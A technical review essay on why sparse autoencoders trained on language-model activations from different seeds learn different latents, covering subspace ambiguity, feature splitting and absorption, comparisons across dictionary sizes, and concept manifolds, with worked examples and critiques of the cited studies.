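The idea that data may determine subspaces without determining axes is older than SAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are an invertible linear mixture of statistically independent sources, and tries to recover those sources. If at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are unique up to order and scale. An essentially unique sparse dictionary is also unique up to order and scale, but because of sparsity rather than independence.

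Some sources depend on each other. For example, the horizontal and vertical positions of a point picked at random from a disc are dependent, because a point far to the right can't also be near the top. Any other pair of perpendicular axes through the centre describes the disc equally well. Independent subspace analysis allows for such dependence by requiring independence only between groups of sources. A group is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into smaller independent parts.

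In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis sketches a proof that every random vector with a finite covariance has a decomposition into irreducible groups. The decomposition is unique except for the order of groups of equal size and an arbitrary invertible transformation within each group. Any Gaussian part of the data also forms a block whose axes are undetermined. Comparing individual axes within a group is therefore pointless, because any choice of axes is equally good.

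Theis also ran three standard ICA algorithms on data with one two-dimensional group and one single source. In 100 runs, none of them recovered the original axes. Two did separate the group from the single source, although they were designed to find individual sources. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, by Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, shows that for certain sources, including elliptically symmetric ones, one can find the groups by running ordinary ICA and then sorting its outputs. By analogy, an SAE might find the right subspaces even if its individual latents are arbitrary, and one would then only need to group the latents.

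The analogy is limited because these theorems assume that the mixture is invertible, which rules out having more sources than dimensions, and that the groups are independent. A typical SAE meets neither condition. The theorems still suggest that the subspace view should require irreducible blocks. Pooling several small blocks into one large subspace makes agreement easier to find but loses the information about which directions belong together.

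### Earlier comparisons between neural networks

Researchers had already looked for shared subspaces among the neurons of separately trained networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that some features recur in several networks and others don't. It also reports that units span low-dimensional subspaces common to several networks, although the basis vectors differ. Gerasimov and colleagues now take essentially the same view of SAEs. One illustration in the 2015 paper shows two four-dimensional subspaces, each spanned by four units in each network.

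Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested the idea with a stricter definition and found little agreement. Two networks don't share a coordinate system, so their directions can't be compared like those of two SAEs trained on the same model. Wang and colleagues therefore represent each neuron by the list of its outputs over many inputs. In their definition, a group of neurons in one network matches a group in the other if every neuron in either group is close to the span of the other group.

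To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all neurons in both layers and removes any neuron that the other network's remaining neurons can't approximate. Each removal shrinks a span, which may make more neurons unmatchable, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes. The similarity score is the share of neurons left. The algorithm can also search for "simple" matches, which can't be split into smaller ones.

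Wang and colleagues trained several types of image classifier, with five differently initialised networks for each experiment. Similarity between networks was very low in most convolutional layers, and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output. They attribute this to all the networks receiving the same images and learning to produce the same labels. Even in these layers, they found very few small matches. They leave open whether the networks learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor way to compare them.

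Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, blames the measure, arguing that networks can have no match in a hidden layer and still produce identical outputs. The numerical example in the paper contains an error, since its second network turns the input (1, 1) into (1, 1) instead of (0, 0). But a correct example is easy to construct. Take two networks with one input $x$ and two hidden neurons each:

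$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

$$g(x) = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

Both networks return $x$ for every input between −1 and 1. On the inputs −1, 0 and 1, the first network's neurons produce the lists (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and the second's produce (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0). No neuron lies in the span of the other network's neurons, so there is no exact match. But the planes spanned by the two pairs of lists share the line through the origin and (−1, 0, 1), which is both networks' output on these inputs. The first principal angle between the planes is therefore zero, and the second is about 35 degrees.

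Wang and colleagues' scores therefore don't rule out shared subspaces. Their rule requires whole neurons to lie in the other network's span, whereas principal angles also reveal shared directions that no single neuron represents. So whether the subspace recurs in a given pair of networks can depend on the measure.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

To find out which latents fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active latents per token. Each run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They estimated each latent's reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 runs in which it had a partner at the 0.7 threshold.

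They call a latent unstable if this probability is at most 0.05 and stable if it is at least 0.95. With 95 comparisons, an unstable latent reappears in at most four other runs, and a stable one in at least 91. In their comparison of SAE types, 9.8 percent of the latents are unstable and 52.2 percent are stable. In their comparison of models and layers, the figures are 8.0 and 44.7 percent for what seems to be the same configuration. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use the first pair, which corresponds to about 1,600 unstable latents per dictionary.

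The shares vary a lot between models and layers. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, the unstable share ranged from 0.5 percent at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B to 21.9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2. With 65,536 latents at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it reached 46.8 percent.

Gerasimov and colleagues describe the middle of the distribution as relatively empty, but 38 percent of the latents (47 percent on the second pair of figures) are neither stable nor unstable. Since the average latent reappears in about 75 percent of the other runs, these intermediate latents must reappear in roughly 60 to 70 percent of them. Unstable latents account for only 30 to 40 percent of all failures to find a partner, and most of the remaining failures involve intermediate latents. Gerasimov and colleagues study the geometry of the stable and unstable latents, so even if the subspace view fully explained the unstable ones, most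 of the disagreement between seeds would remain unexplained.

The automatically written explanations of unstable latents often concern spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor" or contain "div". Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appears in 38.9 percent of explanations for unstable latents and 11.3 percent for stable ones. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1 percent for unstable latents and 32.0 percent for stable ones.

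The change is abrupt, since "phrase" already appears in 20.5 percent of explanations for latents with reappearance probabilities between 0.05 and 0.10. This suggests that latents which almost never recur are a distinct population. Some of their explanations also list unrelated fragments, such as words starting with "Rum", "mist" or "of". Such a latent looks more like an arbitrary axis through a region that encodes spelling than a separate feature.

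### The geometry of the unstable latents

The unstable latents outnumber the dimensions by about two to one, so they could span the entire space by themselves. The ordinary dimension of their span is therefore uninformative. Gerasimov and colleagues use the effective rank instead, which gives little weight to dimensions that the directions barely use. They place the directions side by side in a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, and turn these into shares that add up to 1:

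$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

A set of directions with two equal singular values and no others, as in the plane example, has an effective rank of 2. If the two values are 3 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.75, although the directions still span a plane.

Effective rank tends to rise with the number of directions, and there are far more stable latents than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore cut all sets to the same size, averaging over 50 random selections where necessary. The last column of the table converts their results into dimensions out of 768.

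| Other runs in which the latents reappear | Effective rank as a share of the dimensions | Equivalent number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.587 | 451 |
| at most 4 | 0.649 | 498 |
| at least 91 | 0.808 | 621 |
| all 95 | 0.804 | 617 |

The unstable latents thus occupy a smaller region than the stable ones, by 20 to 27 percent. It is still most of the space.

Gerasimov and colleagues next test whether the region is the same in different runs. They find the $r$-dimensional subspace that contains as much as possible of the squared length of one run's unstable latents, using the singular vectors with the $r$ largest singular values. They then compute how much of the squared length of another run's unstable latents lies in that subspace. This is the subspace overlap defined above, applied to a subspace of adjustable size. For comparison, they compute how much the other run's own best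 $r$-dimensional subspace contains, which is the maximum for any subspace of that size.

Averaged over pairs of runs, a subspace taken from the other run does almost as well as the run's own. This holds for both stable and unstable latents, so the subspace that a run's latents occupy as a group hardly depends on the seed. The result is weaker evidence when the subspace's dimension $r$ is large. At $r = 768$ the subspace is the whole space, so the agreement is automatic. A subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions contains, on average, about 60 percent of a random direction's squared length.

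Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, and applied it to other runs. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that the classifier flags. F1 levelled off at about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared and 0.67 with the cutoff at a probability of 0.1. Scores within a run and across runs were very close, and flagging every latent as unstable would score only about 0.2, so unstable latents must occupy similar parts of the space in different runs.

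The linear classifier's success shows that unstable latents lean towards the same side of the space in every run, which isn't quite evidence that they share a subspace. The classifier scores a direction by its component along one learned vector, so a direction and its opposite receive opposite scores, apart from a constant. But any subspace that contains one also contains the other, so sharing a subspace wouldn't make latents lean towards one side.

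The sparsity of the codes also limits how freely the axes can vary. An unstable latent fires on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, so with about 1,600 of them, roughly three are active on a typical token. If three of the true axes of a 450-dimensional region were enough to represent each token, a typical token would need hundreds after an arbitrary rotation of all the axes. Sparse training would therefore strongly favour the original axes.

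Two explanations would fit the data better. The region might consist of many small subspaces, each with only a few interchangeable axes, like the irreducible groups of independent subspace analysis. Or the activations there might have no sparse structure, and each SAE approximates them roughly with whatever few directions it has. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the unstable latents as a single set, so their measurements can't distinguish these possibilities.

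### A synthetic model with a shared plane

To test whether interchangeable axes can cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 true directions. 80 of the directions are generic, meaning they don't share a smaller subspace, and the other 20 all lie in one plane. Each data point is an equally weighted sum of 8 of the 100 directions. They then trained TopK SAEs on this data with several random seeds.

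The SAEs recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly with every seed. The latents for the 20 directions in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions much less closely. The same split appeared with subspaces of other sizes and other numbers of active directions. As a group, the latents for the plane had a lower effective rank than the rest, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than random subspaces.

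This outcome is consistent with the uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues use, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the theorem's spark condition. Two SAEs can then decompose the same plane differently while being equally sparse.

However, the reappearance probability of 0.25 is surprisingly low if the usual threshold of 0.7 applies. In a plane, a latent has a partner if some latent in the other run lies within about 46 degrees on either side, which is a quarter of the circle. If 20 latents were spread at random over the plane, at least one would fall in that range more than 99 percent of the time, and four evenly spaced latents would guarantee a match. The learned latents must therefore cluster within the plane or point partly out of it, so arbitrary axes inside a perfectly recovered plane can't be the whole explanation, even in this model.

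Mismatches are much more likely in larger subspaces. In 50 dimensions, an arbitrary direction has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching a cosine of 0.7 with any of 16,384 others. Two dictionaries could therefore lie in the same 50-dimensional subspace and have almost no matching latents. This makes the mechanism more plausible for real SAEs than the two-dimensional case suggests, as long as the data leave that many axes undetermined at once.

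Gerasimov and colleagues also checked whether the 20 true directions could be recovered after training. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active. Suppose such a point contains several generic directions $f_i$ and one direction $g$ from the plane, and the SAE represents the generic ones correctly but replaces $g$ with its own unstable direction $\hat g$. Subtracting the reconstruction from the data point and adding back the unstable latent's contribution gives

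$$\Bigl(\sum_i f_i + g\Bigr) - \Bigl(\sum_i f_i + \hat g\Bigr) + \hat g = g$$

If the SAE for the generic part were perfect, every selected point would produce one of the 20 true directions exactly. In practice the results are noisy, so Gerasimov and colleagues grouped them into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres. This substantially improved the match with the true directions, but the match remained incomplete.

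This test complicates the claim that the axes are arbitrary. In the synthetic model, another method can partly recover the true directions from the data, but TopK training fails to pick them out. In the opening example, the data is spread evenly over a plane, so there are no special directions to recover. Because the subspace recurs in both cases, its recurrence doesn't show whether it contains definite features that the SAE missed. Someone who expects individual latents to recur could see the synthetic result as a reason to improve the training method.

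The test would be hard to apply to a language model because it requires knowing the number of true directions in advance. It also didn't lead to a better SAE in the synthetic setting. Explained variance didn't improve when Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the new decoder directions and retrained the encoder. They present the procedure as a diagnostic and claim only that ambiguity within a shared subspace is sufficient to produce unstable latents, explicitly not that it causes every unstable latent in a real SAE.

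### When only one direction is shared

There is at least one other cause. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few activation values are extremely large (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). These values can put most of the variation in the activations along a single direction, the first principal component. TopK SAEs often reconstruct this component with several latents that point only partly along it. When these latents fire together, the parts that point in other directions cancel.

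Call the dominant direction $v$, and let $u$ be any direction perpendicular to it. For an angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, two latents can have the directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

Their sum is $2\cos\theta\, v$, so with equal codes they reconstruct $v$ exactly. Another run can do the same with a different perpendicular direction $u'$. TopK doesn't penalise large codes, so the infinitely many choices of $u$ and $\theta$ are equally good, provided that the budget allows two active latents.

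If $u$ and $u'$ are perpendicular, the cosine between any latent of one run and any latent of the other is $\cos^2\theta$, and so is the subspace overlap. Both are 0.25 at 60 degrees and about 0.03 at 80 degrees. The two planes share only $v$, so the first principal angle is zero and the second is 90 degrees. A reader using either latent matching or subspace overlap could therefore conclude that the runs have almost nothing in common, even though both runs use these latents to reconstruct the same direction.

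Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such latents, which they call tiles, in each of ten language models. At most 2.6 percent of them had a partner in another run. They also took larger clusters of latents whose directions were unusually close to the first principal component, and compared the subspaces these clusters span across runs using the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The most informative clusters are those in two of the larger models, because they span only a small part of the space. The average squared cosine was 0.27 for 114 latents in Pythia-6.9B and 0.36 for 141 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for random subspaces. These clusters share some structure across seeds, but most of each subspace is specific to its run.

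Tiles make up only about 1 percent of the latents that ever fire, and their number didn't grow when Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary's width in a test on GPT-2. Tiles are therefore unlikely to account for most of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

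## The view that one latent in a run corresponds to several in another

Two runs may represent the same thing with different numbers of latents. Suppose one run has a single latent for French text, while the other has separate latents for French verbs and French names. The runs differ only in how finely they divide French text, but a comparison that matches each latent to only one other can miss this. Most of what researchers know about such cases comes from SAEs of different sizes, and it isn't obvious that the same thing happens between seeds.

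### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues cite a 2023 example from Bricken and colleagues. A small SAE had one latent that fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters. A pairwise rule compares the broad latent with one of these at a time, and each fires on only part of the text that the broad latent fires on.

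Absorption is harder to spot. Paulo and Belrose mention a case from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which an SAE has a general latent for words that start with L and a narrower one for the token "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the general latent can fail to fire. If the direction of the "lion" latent already includes the contribution for the letter L, one active latent is enough, which makes the code sparser.

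Absorption changes the directions of latents as well as when they fire. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $u$ the direction for the letter L and $v$ the direction for everything else about lions, and suppose the activation vector for "lion" is $2u + v$. Run A has one latent for each direction. Run B has a latent along $u$ that does not fire on "lion", and a second latent with direction $(2u+v)/\sqrt5$ that reconstructs the activation vector for "lion" by itself.

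The cosine between the two "lion" latents is only 0.45, so A's "lion" latent has no match in B. B's "lion" latent has a close neighbour in A, with a cosine of 0.89, but it is the latent for the letter L. Nearest-neighbour matching would therefore pair B's "lion" latent with A's letter L latent and reject the correct pair. It would also give the two letter L latents a perfect score, although only one of them fires on "lion".

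### Fitting one latent with a few others

The obvious remedy is to compare a latent with a small set of latents. Take a latent like A4 in the first section's table, but with a cosine of 0.65 with each of two perpendicular latents in the other dictionary. It fails the 0.7 threshold twice. Its projection onto the plane of the two latents is $0.65\,b_1 + 0.65\,b_2$, which has a length of

$$\sqrt{0.65^2 + 0.65^2} \approx 0.92$$

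So the latent is 49 degrees away from each partner but only 23 degrees away from the plane they span. Together the two partners reproduce 84.5 percent of its squared length, while a single partner at the threshold reproduces 49 percent. The gain would be smaller if the partners were similar to each other. With a cosine of 0.5 between them, the projection would be only 0.75 long.

To turn this into a measure, take a latent's direction $a$ from one run and the directions $b_j$ from the other. Choose a set $S$ of at most $m$ of them, find the weights that bring their sum closest to $a$, and report the share of squared length that the sum reproduces:

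$$R^2_m = 1 - \min_{|S|\le m,\; w}\; \frac{\|a - \sum_{j \in S} w_j b_j\|^2}{\|a\|^2}$$

With $m = 1$, the score is the square of the best cosine, ignoring sign, so pairwise matching is a special case. For the latent in the example, the score rises from 0.42 with one partner to 0.845 with two. The limit on $m$ is necessary because even a meaningless direction scores higher as $m$ grows.

Trying every set is impractical, since 16,384 latents form 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion triples. One can instead add latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit, or fit all of them at once with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero.

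The same regression works on activations. One records how strongly every latent fires on many tokens, then predicts one latent's activations from those of a few latents in the other run. The fit should be scored on text not used for fitting, because with thousands of candidate latents and a target that fires on only a handful of tokens, some candidates will fit by luck. A fit between directions can't be checked on held-out data in the same way, since there is only one vector to fit, but one can test whether the chosen latents also predict the target's firing on new text.

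The two versions can disagree. Fitting the direction of B's "lion" latent takes two latents from A, but predicting its activations takes only A's "lion" latent, because both "lion" latents fire on the same token. For the letter L, the two runs' latents have identical directions, but predicting when A's letter latent fires requires adding B's letter latent and B's "lion" latent. Predicting when B's letter latent fires requires subtracting A's "lion" latent from A's letter latent, so a regression that allows only positive weights would miss this relationship.

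### Neurons in separately trained networks

Researchers used this kind of regression on neurons long before SAEs. For *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy. They ran the same images through all four and correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another network.

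One-to-one matching worked well in the first convolutional layer but poorly in deeper ones. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one of the six is matched with an almost unrelated unit.

They then predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with an L1 penalty on the weights. The table combines the matching and prediction results.

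| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Error, moderate penalty | Error, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

In the first two layers, a moderate penalty sets most of the weights to zero but hardly raises the error. With Li and colleagues' preferred settings, a prediction used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer, with an error of 0.235, and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that these layers contain both units that recur individually and units whose information is spread over a few units in the other network.

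The evidence is good only for the first layer. The strongest penalty presumably removes nearly all the weights, in which case the last column shows roughly the error of predicting nothing. The sparse prediction reduces that error by more than half in the first layer but only by about a quarter in the second. In the second layer, a few units predict about as well as many, but neither prediction is accurate.

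Li and colleagues draw no strong conclusion about the deeper layers, where the networks may differ or the fitting may have failed. There is some reason to suspect the fitting at the fifth layer, where the error is lower with a moderate penalty than without one. A penalty can't lower the error on the data used for fitting when the fitting converges. Either the unpenalised fit hadn't converged, or the errors were measured on held-out images. Li and colleagues don't say whether they were.

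Their last method, spectral clustering, finds groups in both networks at once. It treats all units of both networks as points in one graph, with stronger links between more correlated units. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to place strongly linked units near each other, then sorts the units into a chosen number of clusters. One cluster in the second layer contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. Other clusters contained units from only one network, so some groups also had no counterpart.

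### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight L1-penalized SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They compared the SAEs by "stitching", moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one without retraining. Adding a latent should lower the reconstruction error if it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the smaller SAE already has that information, the error should rise because the reconstruction contains the same contribution twice.

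Leask and colleagues couldn't test every combination of latents, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. They called those below 0.7 "novel latents" and those above it "reconstruction latents". When they added latents to the smaller SAE one at a time, the novel latents tended to lower the error and the reconstruction latents tended to raise it.

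Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. The full 1,536-latent SAE has an error 18 percent lower than the smallest SAE's, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement.

One novel latent fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher when this latent fires than when it doesn't, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. This suggests that the smaller SAE represents the phrase poorly rather than dividing it among several latents.

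A cosine of 0.7 is about what one would expect if each latent had at most one counterpart. Suppose an input consists of a single direction $a$ of length one, and the smaller SAE reconstructs only its projection onto that SAE's latents, which has length $R$. The squared error is $1 - R^2$. If we add a latent that contributes all of $a$, the reconstruction exceeds $a$ by the projection, and the squared error becomes $R^2$. Adding the latent therefore helps only if $R$ is below about 0.71. When a single latent produces the projection, $R$ is the cosine between that latent and $a$.

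For Gemma-2-2B, Leask and colleagues compared two published SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and found a different dividing line, at 0.4. A single latent with a cosine of 0.4 reproduces only 16 percent of a direction's squared length, less than the 50 percent break-even point calculated above. Other latents in the smaller SAE presumably supply most of the difference. This is probably the best evidence in the study that one latent can correspond to several. A threshold of 0.7 would count all the latents with cosines between 0.4 and 0.7 as missing.

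Leask and colleagues replaced latents by linking every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapping whole connected groups. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four stages, first adding the novel latents and then swapping groups. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. According to the main text, they also improved reconstruction on average, but according to an appendix caption, they generally made it worse. Both can be true if a few large improvements outweigh many small declines.

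Some groups fit the usual pattern of splitting, in which one latent in the smaller SAE becomes two in the larger one. In others, a single latent in the larger SAE resembles several in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Training for sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even if colour and shape are independent.

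This example also shows that the regression score depends on which run is the target. If all six directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the latents for "blue" and "square" reproduce the "blue square" latent perfectly. But the three latents for blue combinations reproduce only 75 percent of the squared length of "blue", and even all nine combinations reach only 83 percent. A seed comparison would need to report the score with each run as the target.

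### Taking decoder directions apart

If large SAEs learn combinations, a second SAE trained on their decoder directions should recover the parts. Leask and colleagues trained such a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and an average of four were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

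The explanations of a latent's meta-latents helped identify the latent. GPT-4o-mini received these explanations and had to choose the latent's own explanation from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20 percent.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with that of the nearest ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, the fit became only slightly worse. The experiment is therefore close to regressing each latent of a large SAE on about four latents of a small one. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, which is a lot for four latents but leaves nearly half unexplained. Leask and colleagues measured this on the same directions they used for training.

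Leask et al. call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones. They conclude that no single dictionary size yields canonical units, because small SAEs are incomplete and the latents of large ones often aren't atomic. They recommend trying several sizes for each task and leave open whether canonical units exist. In their preprint, Paulo and Belrose similarly describe SAEs as dividing the activation space into categories that can be divided further.

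Leask and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for the SAEs they studied, but it doesn't rule out atoms in the model. Peng and colleagues' theorem makes atoms unique only at their own dictionary size and sparsity, so we should expect SAEs of other sizes to differ. Decomposing "Einstein" into interpretable parts also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with those parts.

### From sizes to seeds

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different sizes. Leask and colleagues made one comparison between seeds, using GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents. On average, 94 percent of the latents had a nearest neighbour above 0.7 in the other run. The remaining 6 percent compares with 43 percent when the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents. The splitting they found between sizes is therefore weak evidence of splitting between seeds. The 94 percent figure may not carry over to TopK SAEs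 either, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1 SAEs were by far the most stable kind on GPT-2.

Latents can still split differently between seeds when the SAEs are the same size. One run could have three latents for base64 and one for French, while another has one for base64 and three for French. A brief search found no study that tests this by fitting a latent from one seed with several latents from another, or by stitching SAEs that differ only in their seed. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares matching by cosine with matching by optimal transport. It may be the closest to such a test, because some forms of optimal transport can match one latent to several others.

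The results of pairwise matching do limit what kinds of splitting can be common. Suppose one run splits a broad latent into $n$ narrow ones that have a cosine of $\rho$ with each other, and the broad direction lies in the middle of them. Its cosine with each narrow latent is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If $\rho$ is at least 0.49, this cosine similarity is at least 0.7 for any $n$. All the narrow latents would then count as matched under the nearest-neighbour rule, but only one could be paired with the broad latent under the one-to-one rule. Since Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matched latents under both rules, splits into similar latents must be rare between their seeds.

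This test would miss splits into dissimilar latents, but a split into two or three of them can't explain the typical mismatch that Paulo and Belrose found. When their two matchings disagreed about a latent's partner, the average cosine was 0.33. Two perpendicular latents that each have that cosine with a direction reproduce only 22 percent of its squared length, and eight reproduce 87 percent. Absorption could still explain low cosines, because the latents involved aren't perpendicular. In the "lion" example, two latents fit the missing direction perfectly even though the higher of their cosines with it is 0.45.

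Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because training settings affect it differently from seed disagreement. They cite a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues in which longer training increases absorption, whereas in their own experiments it increased agreement between seeds. They also write that absorption increases "when sparsity is decreased". This phrase is ambiguous, but their argument only works if it means fewer active latents, which also increased agreement between seeds. Only dictionary size fits the absorption hypothesis, since larger dictionaries have both more absorption and more disagreement.

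This is good reason to think that something other than absorption dominates, though absorption may still play a part. Longer training could make most latents converge while absorption keeps a minority apart. Paulo and Belrose also looked for absorption directly and found none, but they note that the available metric had mostly been used on the residual stream and may not work on the MLP outputs they studied.

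Their argument doesn't apply to splitting, and the indirect evidence there is slightly more favourable. Karvonen and colleagues found more splitting in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in ReLU SAEs. This fits the lower stability of TopK SAEs on GPT-2, but not their high consistency in Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia and Gemma.

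## The view that groups of latents represent one concept

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. The days of the week come in a cycle and colours shade into one another, so a model might represent the days as points around a circle and the colours as points on a curved surface. Each latent would then cover only part of the concept, and only a group of latents would cover all of it. If autoencoders trained from two seeds divide the same circle at different places, they will share no individual latents, but each will have a group of latents that covers the circle.

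A group of latents that represents the days of the week has to fire on mentions of those days. Sharing a subspace doesn't guarantee this, because two sets of latents can span the same subspace and fire on different texts. The shared-subspace view still describes this case better than feature splitting does, since feature splitting involves a broad latent for the whole week, and neither run needs to have one.

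### Concepts that vary along a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differ mainly in one quantity, such as a temperature, a year or a colour code, and projected the last-token activations onto their main principal components. The days of the week formed a circle, the years a helix, the temperatures a line, and the colours a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation in small steps from the centre of the Wednesday points to the centre of the Thursday points, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape. The researchers call these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, but leave open whether real activations meet the strict definition.

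In their picture, an activation vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the text, $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into the activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this reduces to the usual assumption that each concept has one direction.

Several sets of latents can cover a manifold equally well. For example, the manifold might be a circle of hues. One run might learn six latents centred on red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, each firing on a sixth of the circle. Another run might also learn six, but centred halfway between those colours. If all hues are equally common in the data, both sets reconstruct them equally well. Each latent shares half its hues with one latent in the other run and half with another, so none has an exact counterpart,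 but the two groups fire on the same texts.

Comparing decoder directions may not reveal that two runs tile the circle differently. If the circle is flat and centred on the SAE's offset, neighbouring latents from the two runs are only 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87, so every latent passes the 0.7 threshold. Different tilings can therefore explain why some latents have no match in the other run only if each run has very few latents for the concept, or if the curve bends through more dimensions, so that the directions for neighbouring hues are less similar.

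The argument also assumes that the concept's values are spread out evenly. The names of the days are seven separate words, which makes both runs more likely to learn the same seven latents. Seeds should therefore agree better on days than on colours or temperatures.

Bhalla and colleagues propose that equivalent bases and tilings explain why SAEs differ between seeds, but they don't test this. Their appendices compare SAEs of different kinds, widths and sparsity levels, but not SAEs that differ only in their seed. The explanation also doesn't obviously apply to the unstable latents in GPT-2, since these often concern spelling patterns, which don't form a clear continuum.

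### Capture, tiling and dilution

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues say that it "captures" the manifold if a small fixed group of latents $S^*$ reconstructs every point $x_m$ on it to within some error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Bigl\|x_m - \sum_{i \in S^*} z_i(x_m)\, a_i\Bigr\| \le \varepsilon$$

The group may have no more latents than the dimensions the manifold occupies. A circle has one degree of freedom but occupies a plane, so its group may have two latents. Two seeds could capture a manifold with different directions, but their groups would span nearly the same subspace, so subspace overlap would reveal the agreement.

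The alternative is tiling, in which different latents fire on different parts of the manifold. In its clean form, shattering, only one or a few latents fire at each point, and which ones fire changes along the manifold. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire at every point. Neighboring points share many of these latents, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

A theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace and the dictionary contains $k$ latents that span exactly this subspace. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If

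$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

and the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, then an idealised encoder captures it with an error of the same order. The condition on $\mu$ is called incoherence. It requires all cosines to be below 1/3 for a manifold in a plane, below 1/5 in three dimensions and below 1/7 in four.

The theorem assumes that the right latents exist, so it doesn't show that training will find them. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with a search procedure that adds directions one at a time, and it covers only points on a single manifold, although real activations mix several. The incoherence condition is strict because it applies to the whole dictionary, so a single pair of latents anywhere in it with a cosine of 0.4 is enough to violate the condition.

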